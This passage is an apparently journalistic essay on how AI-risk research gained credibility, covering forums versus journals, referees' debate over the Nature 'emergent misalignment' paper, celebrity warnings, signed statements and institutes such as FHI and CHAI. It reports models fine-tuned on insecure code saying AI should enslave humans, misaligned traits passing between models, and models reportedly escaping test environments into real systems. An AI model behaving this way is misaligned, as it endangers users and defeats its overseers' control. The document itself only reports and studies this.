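The social scientist Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues covered career advice, safety research, forecasting and prizes as well as forums in their ethnography, according to Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). They mainly argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career based on what people say there, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading the forums' safety papers in the evenings.

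Forum discussion, forecasting and prizes together did much of what journals do in other fields. Forum users voted posts up or down and criticised them in the comments, often within hours. Forecasters estimated probabilities for questions that no experiment could answer. Prizes gave unknown authors money and recognition. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views about the future of AI, months before the exchange went bankrupt.

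But the people judging the work mostly belonged to the community themselves. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. The forum's moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough, according to Transformer. A professor with a serious objection could publish it elsewhere, but would have to earn the members' trust before posting it on the forum.

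Publishing outside mainstream venues deprived the field of some useful criticism. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, avoid those venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. A reviewer from their field could have pointed that out before publication. Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risks, co-wrote a critique of his own field. In *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, his co-author complained more broadly that the field had adopted ideas such as differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them, while the critique had faced an "unbelievably high" burden of proof. The post is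 one side's account of a dispute, but it also shows that the community's own forums did carry criticism of the community.

The forums also affected how outsiders saw the research. LessWrong hosts technical work on alignment next to posts about transhumanism. Krueger wrote there that some established academics conclude its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where confidence is highest and knowledge lowest. In 2023 he listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual venues, and none was a criticism of peer review. The researchers said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

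Ahmed and colleagues explain how a community can sustain a set of beliefs, but they don't test whether those beliefs are true, and a close-knit group can be right. Mainstream machine learning also relies on informal channels such as preprints and social media, but AI safety seems unusual in how often the people who fund, write and judge the work come from the same social circle.

### The case for forums

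The usual defence of publishing outside journals and conferences is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A delay that long could make a paper useless if it describes a danger in a model that companies are selling now.

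Peer review in computer science is worse than its reputation among outsiders. The work is hard and unpaid, and enough overworked reviewers have handed it to ChatGPT that ICML condemned the practice on its ethics page. The thoughtful comments under a good forum post may well be more useful than three hurried reviews. Forums also help people publish unwelcome findings, because an independent researcher with a LessWrong account can post without anyone's approval. A former OpenAI employee described the company's approval process for papers as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who were more concerned with how a result looked than with whether it was right.

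The better argument for forums is that they are open to strange ideas. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. According to a paper that the Alignment Journal's founders use as an example, the first proofs that such an agent would, under strong assumptions, have no reason to replace its own theory were published in 2025. Probably no journal would have reviewed the original post, and without the forum the theory might never have been proposed.

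Neither argument is a reason to stay out of journals for good. Authors can post a result at once and submit it afterwards.

### *Science* and *Nature*

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. They warned that companies were racing to build systems that act autonomously, safety research was lagging, and governments were unprepared. The article, which had circulated as a preprint since the previous autumn, appeared in the journal's policy section and reported no new experiment. Its publication shows that the editors thought the warning deserved their readers' attention, but doesn't establish whether the warning was correct.

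In 2026, *Nature* published an experimental paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The team called this effect "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, so flawed code alone doesn't explain it.

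The team posted a preprint in February 2025 and presented the work at ICML that year. *Nature* received the manuscript in April, accepted it in November and published it in January 2026. Of the 39 works cited in the paper's main text, 17 are preprints, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and several of the best-known alignment experiments of 2024.

The *Peer Review File*, which *Nature* released with the article, records a disagreement between anonymous referees about the result's importance. One found it surprising and important, and thought it belonged in a broad journal because society increasingly cares how models acquire bad values. Another called the observations "original, but of questionable significance" and wanted evidence from subjects other than code and tests of possible defences. This referee also wanted a different name, arguing that "emergent" sounded like hype and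 misused a term from the study of complex systems.

The revised paper kept the name and added a discussion of other teams' experiments, which had found the same effect after training on bad medical or financial advice. The supportive referee took the amount of follow-up work as a sign of the paper's significance. The critical referee discounted that work because it had not been peer reviewed, and also argued that the result was unsurprising, since a 2024 study had already found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests.

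That objection doesn't fit the data very well, because the models trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. The critic still had substantial reservations in the second round of review, but *Nature* accepted the insecure-code paper. Outsiders who know only that it passed peer review wouldn't know how divided the referees were.

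A second result took a similar route. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) posted it on an Anthropic blog in July 2025. In their study, a "student" model acquired a "teacher" model's preference for owls after training on number sequences the teacher had generated. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way, but only when both started from the same base model. *Nature* published the study with a commentary in 2026, according to Nature Asia.

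The journal also brought publicity that few preprints get. Its publisher issued a news release on emergent misalignment, and Scimex ran it with expert reaction in *AIs behaving badly*. Science Media Centre Spain asked outside researchers, such as the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll, to explain the finding.

### A code of conduct and a new journal

Most alignment research will never appear in *Nature*, and two projects in 2026 tried to make this research easier for outsiders to trust. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University wrote *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the code of research conduct from July. His starting point is that mainstream AI researchers show that a system can do something, usually on average, while safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even in rare cases and even if it behaves differently when people test it.

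Navaie finds mainstream practice inadequate for this in five respects: researchers measure average instead of worst-case performance, share too little evidence, rarely check results independently, understate uncertainty, and give little credit to people who find mistakes. Under his eight principles, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release code and data, report failures, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. They could withhold dangerous or confidential details if they listed what was missing and explained why. Reviewers would score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. A good score would mean that outsiders can check the research, but it would not certify any AI system as safe.

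In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations properly and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends up to 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. He also had no comparison group of mainstream AI papers, where he says independent replication is uncommon too. The pilot therefore supports the claim that safety research gets little independent checking, but not that it gets less than the rest of AI. Adoption is also difficult, because a laboratory that is alone in following the code takes on extra work that its rivals avoid.

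The Alignment Journal is a more conventional remedy. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, argue that alignment research is scattered across venues that each fail it in some way:

| Venue | What it offers | What the founders find wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional journals | Coverage of many disciplines | Slow, expensive and conservative; editors often don't know the alignment literature |
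| Machine-learning conferences | Prestige and some strong safety papers | Too much weight on short-term capabilities; rushed reviewers; little room for work outside computer science |
| Workshops | Some high-quality research | Weak selection, costly attendance and no formal publication |
| Preprints, institute reports and forums | Speed, and close scrutiny of a few papers | Little expert review of most papers, and no academic credit for reviewers |

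The journal's founders want it to make the best results clear to researchers in neighbouring fields and to funders. To get better reviews, they plan to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 per review. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders admit that payment could look like another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, and that some government employees and foreign students couldn't accept it.

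The public summary, or "reviewer abstract", may be the most useful feature for outsiders. One reviewer of each accepted paper describes its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and the journal prints this next to the authors' abstract. In a trial at a 2025 conference, one reviewer called a paper's main result a "fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one, which a scientist from another field could hardly have learned from the authors. The authors have some power over the text because they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors can't agree on the summary's wording, but the trial produced very little conflict. Reviewers stay anonymous during the review, and the journal would normally publish their names once it accepts the paper.

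A new journal has no reputation of its own, so it depends on the reputations of the people who run it. The eight senior editors of the Alignment Journal include Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, the Stanford professor Benjamin Van Roy, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI. Its seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety at OpenAI. The journal's first-year funding comes mainly from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its editors are more independent of the community than its funding is.

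The journal's scope is narrow. A paper's main claim has to remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Theorems, impossibility results and precise conceptual arguments qualify, and the editors want more negative results. They will normally reject benchmark papers, and tests of what a model can do or tends to do, unless these come with a theoretical or conceptual advance. The journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, so a paper like the one on emergent misalignment might be accepted, but much experimental work would not. The restriction should help the journal look rigorous, but it will also exclude many of the experiments that a biologist or an engineer would find easiest to follow.

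By September 2026 the journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is too new to have changed many outsiders' minds.

### Did the venue make the difference?

AI risk gained credibility while its literature was moving into better venues, but better evidence could have caused both changes. The timing counts against a large role for *Science* and *Nature*. In the AI Impacts surveys, the share of AI researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose from about half in 2016 to more than two-thirds in 2022, before either journal had published the papers described here. Conference papers and workshops may have contributed to that rise, but so may the rapid improvement of AI systems, and the surveys can't separate the two effects.

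Emergent misalignment allows a cleaner comparison because the finding stayed much the same while the venue changed. Several teams, including one at OpenAI, extended it within months of the preprint and well before *Nature* accepted the article, so their interest evidently didn't depend on journal publication. One referee cited that interest as a reason to publish, which means credibility among AI researchers helped the paper get into *Nature*. *Superintelligence* is the opposite case, since it had an excellent publisher but no experiments and little success among AI researchers. However, a book from 2014 and a paper from 2026 differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

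Scientists in other disciplines can't easily check an alignment experiment, so the name of the journal probably matters more to them. Researchers could test this directly by showing them the same abstract, labelled at random as a forum post, a preprint or a *Nature* article, and asking whether they would read or cite it. The experiment in which reviewers judged the same finance paper under different authors' names suggests the label could matter a good deal.

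Venues can also change what evidence researchers produce. Machine-learning conferences expect a proof or an experiment, so researchers who wanted to publish there had a reason to produce one. *Nature*'s critical referee asked whether emergent misalignment occurred outside coding, and the authors added the evidence from medicine and finance in response.

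## Prominent scientists and signed statements

A claim can also gain credibility without being published in a journal, if a famous scientist endorses it publicly. The endorsement adds credibility because the scientist has a reputation to lose, and because people assume that someone with good judgement in one subject has good judgement in others. The second reason is weaker. How well a reputation transfers depends mostly on how close the scientist's own field is to the claim, and on whether the scientist gains by being believed.

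### Hawking and the physicists

On 1 May 2014, shortly after the release of the film *Transcendence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent, a British newspaper, according to a University of Nottingham blog. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". The article ended with a note on their credentials, which included Hawking's prize for work on quantum gravity and Wilczek's Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force.

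Hawking, Russell and their co-authors pointed out that no physical law stops particles from being arranged so that they compute better than a human brain, a claim well within a physicist's competence. They took the next step, that such machines could keep improving their own design, from Good and Vinge, and expertise in physics does not help in judging it. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was the only author with professional knowledge of the subject, but the newspaper's headline named only Hawking.

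The authors complained that little serious research on these questions was being done outside four non-profit institutes. One of them was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the University of Cambridge (2014) noted a few days later that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on its advisory board. The credentials printed in the newspaper did not mention this. An advisory board seat is a minor interest, and people usually accept one because they already care about the subject, but readers should have been told.

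*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) uses the term "expanding experts" for prestigious people who speak with authority outside their own field. It follows such people's warnings about AI through the press from 2014 to 2018 and traces their influence on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. AI specialists were largely absent from these debates. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. They said that hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating their own promises slightly to win funding.

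Galanos makes a good case that fame decided who got heard. It is harder to show that the celebrities changed policy, since officials were also hearing about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and rapid progress in deep learning in the same years. Specialists' absence from the press doesn't mean they disagreed, and many signed an open letter about AI in January 2015. Hawking probably did more to make the subject familiar than to make it credible among AI researchers, who could reply that he didn't work on AI.

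### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Bengio began to campaign on the subject the same year.

Both men had changed their minds, which makes their warnings more informative than those of people who had always been worried. Someone who gives up a comfortable view of his own life's work has probably seen something that persuaded him. Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, until the performance of recent language models changed his mind.

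Geoffrey Hinton's expertise supports some of his claims better than others. He is an excellent judge of how neural networks learn, and therefore of whether they might soon outperform people. He has also put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That estimate did not come from his experiments, and it depends on what companies build, how governments respond and how future systems behave.

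In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The prize was for neural network research dating back to the 1980s, so it gave nobody a new reason to accept his forecast. It may still have led scientists in other fields to take him more seriously, because many biologists and chemists have never heard of the Turing Award. The effect could be large, since reviewers rated the finance paper much more favorably when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

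In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes another change that helped Hinton. Specialists in neural networks used to avoid the label "AI", partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations. The label was more associated with researchers in symbolic AI, who build systems from explicit rules and who often criticised talk of existential risk. Once neural networks became the dominant method, Hinton embraced the label again, and a specialist in neural networks could speak for AI as a whole.

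LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, disagreed with the other two. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called warnings of doom "preposterously ridiculous", according to an article reposted by The Living Library. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the debate "an absurd use of our time". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence of existential risk than in 1950.

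An outsider who decides to trust Turing Award winners therefore finds that they disagree. Judged by their interests, Hinton and Bengio are more credible, since Hinton had left his company job and Bengio was a university professor, while LeCun and Gomez worked for companies that develop AI. But LeCun's main argument, that language models lack much of what human-level intelligence requires, could be right whoever employs him. Those who dismiss the risk also need more certainty than those who warn of it. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

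### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition but didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

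Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). It contained little new information, and Gizmodo noted that Coxon himself acknowledged he was revealing no secrets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when many others hadn't. One plausible reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, as Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports.

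Another reason may be who was speaking. Senator Bernie Sanders responded that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future, treating the warning as a confession. People generally find a statement more believable when it goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worried employee has a 2% chance of saying so in public and an unworried one has a 0.1% chance of saying the same thing. Hearing the warning then multiplies the odds that the speaker is sincere by 2/0.1, or 20. If alarming talk helps to sell the product, the second figure might be 1%, and the odds would only double.

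Sceptics think that alarming talk sells the product because it makes AI seem all-powerful. This doesn't explain Coxon's behaviour very convincingly. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, though he did gain a great deal of attention.

Hubinger's motives are harder to judge because he still worked for Anthropic, which was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people took his post for either a blunder or "fear marketing". But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product is unlikely to raise its share price. Goedecke adds, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, that people in the field have been writing about this danger since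 the mid-2000s, long before any company had a chatbot to sell. That is good evidence that the belief is sincere, although a company can still benefit from it.

Hubinger could be sincere and still be wrong. He worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so he probably brought much of his concern with him. People who fear AI are more likely to apply for jobs in AI safety, and agreement among people in the field partly reflects who applied. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) writes that insiders may see weaknesses that others can't, and that their testimony can justify urgent investigation. But he wants to know whether they are reporting an experiment, extrapolating a trend or giving a personal estimate. Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate, whereas his remark that Anthropic had no plan was a report on his own job, which he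 knows about as well as anyone could.

Some outsiders acted on the warning without believing it. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't think agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he called for action against AI companies because, by their own account, they were building something they might be unable to control. He wanted them to stop developing agents that run for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* likewise thought the incidents on record justified tighter oversight, not panic.

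### Who counts as an expert

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objected to how journalists had covered the episode. He found it odd that a junior researcher had set off such a panic by repeating old claims, and was dismayed that so few reporters asked where those claims came from. Most assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

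Ball blames the AI industry, which he thinks has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this view, Coxon and Hubinger became authorities on human extinction because reporters treated them that way. Bender had told the BBC in May that the companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Other critics in the same article said that such warnings distract from present harms.

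Ball is right that training language models doesn't qualify anyone to forecast extinction. The reporting also made the forecasts look more alike than they were. Hubinger's figure was for extinction within a decade, Hinton's had no such deadline, and the 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was for things going "really, really badly". Axios explains that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as it would an aircraft's failure rate.

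Ball is less convincing when he says that the industry imposed the story. He himself cites Bostrom's book and Hawking's prophecies as earlier versions of it, and neither man worked for an AI company. His criticism of expertise also applies to sceptics such as Bender, whose knowledge of language doesn't qualify her to say that extinction won't happen. If nobody is an expert on the question, reassurance from eminent people deserves as little deference as their warnings.

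### What signatures can show

One worried scientist is easier to dismiss than several hundred, and campaigners have organised five prominent statements since 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, organised the 2015 letter, the March 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the other two.

| Date | What the signers called for | Some of the signers | Signatures |
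|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research to make AI "robust and beneficial" | Hawking, Russell, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Elon Musk | Over 8,000 |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell, Musk | Over 30,000 |
| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Over 350 at release |
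| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | Over 100,000 |
| November 2026 | Rejection of Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker, Thomas Dietterich, Nate Soares | About 90 named on its website |

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter was mild enough for both Yann LeCun and Stephen Hawking to sign. It called for research into how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and did not mention extinction. Within days, it led Elon Musk to give the institute $10 million for research grants, which AI researchers could apply for without believing that machines might take over.

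The March 2023 letter called for a pause, a specific demand that people could reject. Hinton didn't sign it, and no leading company paused. The institute also hadn't checked the early signatures. LeCun's name appeared on the list, and he had to announce that he hadn't signed and disagreed with the letter's premise.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety avoided both problems. It confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and cut the text to one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers on the first day. The list divided them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", so readers could see roughly who was speaking outside their field. Martin Hellman, one of three Turing Award winners whom the organisers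 advertised, had won for cryptography and was listed in the second group.

A short statement attracts more signatures because each extra claim gives people another reason not to sign. Suppose 80% of experts accept each claim. Up to 80% could then sign a statement that makes one claim. If it makes five and experts judge each one independently, only about 33% will accept them all (0.8⁵). In practice, people who accept one claim are often more likely to accept the others, so the drop would usually be smaller.

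Because the statement was only one sentence long, it committed its signers to very little. It gave no probability, date or remedy, and it didn't distinguish an AI that escapes control from a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei could sign it and go on building more powerful systems without contradicting themselves. The statement was also easy to overinterpret. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside reducing the risk of nuclear war, which doesn't imply that the two dangers are equally likely or equally bad.

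The organisers also had a more modest aim, which they gave in the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They wrote that experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many took those risks seriously. A list of names can do this even if it changes nobody's mind about AI, because researchers who are privately worried learn that Hinton and Bengio are worried as well. This may be the best way to understand the statement's effect. The AI Impacts surveys found no rise in researchers' own estimates of extreme risk between 2022 and 2023. But in a separate survey of NLP researchers by Michael and colleagues, respondents misjudged their colleagues' opinions on several questions, so researchers could learn something new from a public list of names.

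The October 2025 statement was nearly as short but demanded much more. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed it, not even those who had signed in 2023. The organisers recruited widely among politicians, entertainers and religious leaders. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published the following March with the backing of trade unions and faith groups, went further in the same direction. Steve Bannon's signature gives a chemist no evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous, but it may matter more to legislators than Bengio's.

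The latest statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, attacked Anthropic's credibility. The Center for AI Safety published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The signers accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *Not a safe AI company*, reports that the Center also accused the company of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei had signed the Center's statement on extinction risk from AI three years earlier.

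The scientists who signed included Pearl, a Turing Award winner, the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Oliver Hart, and three Fields Medal winners. Signing didn't imply accepting the AI risk argument, because the text attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic and doesn't endorse it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Soares, who leads MIRI, thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Émile Torres campaigns against the ideas that inspired much of AI safety. Dietterich had complained about the "AI-doomer" perspective of the AI Impacts survey. All four could sign because people who consider the warnings true and people who consider them hype can both object to a company that profits from them.

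## Endorsement by universities, professional societies and governments

An institution that takes up a subject usually commits more than someone who signs a statement, which takes a few minutes and requires nothing further. It creates paid posts for studying the subject, brings in money, and trains students who take the subject to other departments and companies. Its appointment panels and rounds of review make people with no stake in the subject look at it, and it can outlast the enthusiasm of whoever started the work. But institutions vary a lot in how much of this they provide, and some of the most prestigious ones connected with AI risk provided rather little.

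### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 with enough money for three years. The money came from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, as a small part of his gift of over £70 million, then the largest in the university's history. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom had heard Martin wanted to fund research about the future, and made his case to Oxford's development office. Oxford therefore agreed to house a subject that a donor would pay for, which is a weaker endorsement than choosing it over rival proposals.

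Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who stayed until it closed, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that ordinary academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline. FHI began with none of these, so such funders would probably have turned it down. In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, who took on less relevant work for income, including an EU project on human enhancement. Outside academics sat on the appointment panels, and staff felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. They produced 40 journal papers in under two years. But AI was not yet a core part of their academic research, and FHI hired technical AI safety researchers only in 2011 and 2012, so the strictest academic scrutiny fell mostly on other subjects.

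FHI received much more money after *Superintelligence*. The European Research Council, which awards grants by scientific competition, gave €2 million for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the second grant was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. FHI grew to about 40 staff. Its researchers also began to publish at AI conferences, because AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science. Sandberg, who worked at FHI and so is not a neutral judge, thinks this helped make the field credible.

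Relations with the faculty got worse as FHI grew. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had become bigger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. FHI staff complained that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into their account, and the faculty ended up paying for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, which left much of the 2018 grant unspent. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

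Outsiders could easily take FHI's closure for Oxford's verdict on its ideas. *Biopolitical Times*, a publication critical of human genetic engineering, responded with *End of the Future of Humanity*, which called FHI's interests "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". There had also been a scandal over a 1996 email in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence. He apologised for the email in January 2023, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

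The evidence suggests that FHI closed more because of administrative problems than because of its ideas or the scandal. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. In its public statement, Oxford recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, was still open under the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024. In a passage that Pablo (2024) excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandberg accepts part of the blame, saying that FHI had not put enough effort into university politics and had several times misjudged how its messages would come across.

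### Cambridge and Berkeley

Martin Rees, the astronomer who had dismissed early talk of runaway machine intelligence in 2003, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. CSER's *About us* page quotes the founders' aim of steering some of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and some "of the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence", towards human survival.

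Tallinn thought that the field lacked money, talent and reputation in 2011, and that academics needed all three before they would bet their careers on it. At an anniversary panel reported by CSER (2021), he said its reputation had greatly improved, partly because a centre now had both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title. Rees's reputation also helped, though he had earned it in astronomy rather than AI. *Carl Feinberg*, a profile of one of CSER's donors, describes how respect for Rees led Feinberg to the centre.

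The University of Cambridge's name did not at first protect its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) from ridicule. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist who joined as an early postdoc, remembered articles about "supermen saving the world" in her first week, and worried that people would dismiss the centre as a vanity project. By 2021 its researchers had published five papers in *Nature* group journals within a few months. CSER also studies pandemics and climate change, so its overall publication record is only indirect evidence of how scientists viewed AI risk. The centre has become a more ordinary part of the university. In 2023 it joined the larger Institute for Technology and Humanity, through which Cambridge now offers a PhD programme.

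Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. It was housed in the university's AI laboratory, where mainstream researchers were very likely to encounter it. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to start it, hoping that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure a place for AI risk research within machine learning. The foundation chose Russell partly for his good reputation in the field. It estimated a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good. The foundation apparently did not think that a famous director and university would be enough to ensure the centre's success.

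CHAI grew quickly to nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate students and postdocs (CHAI, 2022). *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) recorded that its student researchers published 32 papers in the following year. In one project, researchers beat Go programs that play better than any human, using a simple strategy that would not have fooled any human opponent. Four students finished their doctorates. One became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and the others went to DeepMind, a postdoc at Berkeley and the safety organisation FAR.AI.

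Where those students went is better evidence of credibility than the centre's size, because Carnegie Mellon had no obligation to hire anyone from CHAI. The centre's funding is weaker evidence, since most of it came from donors who were already worried about AI. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 with almost $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop, paid for by the National Science Foundation, only in October 2022. An AI researcher who admires the Go result has learned that AI systems can fail in unexpected ways, which is a much weaker claim than that they might escape human control.

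### Two professional societies

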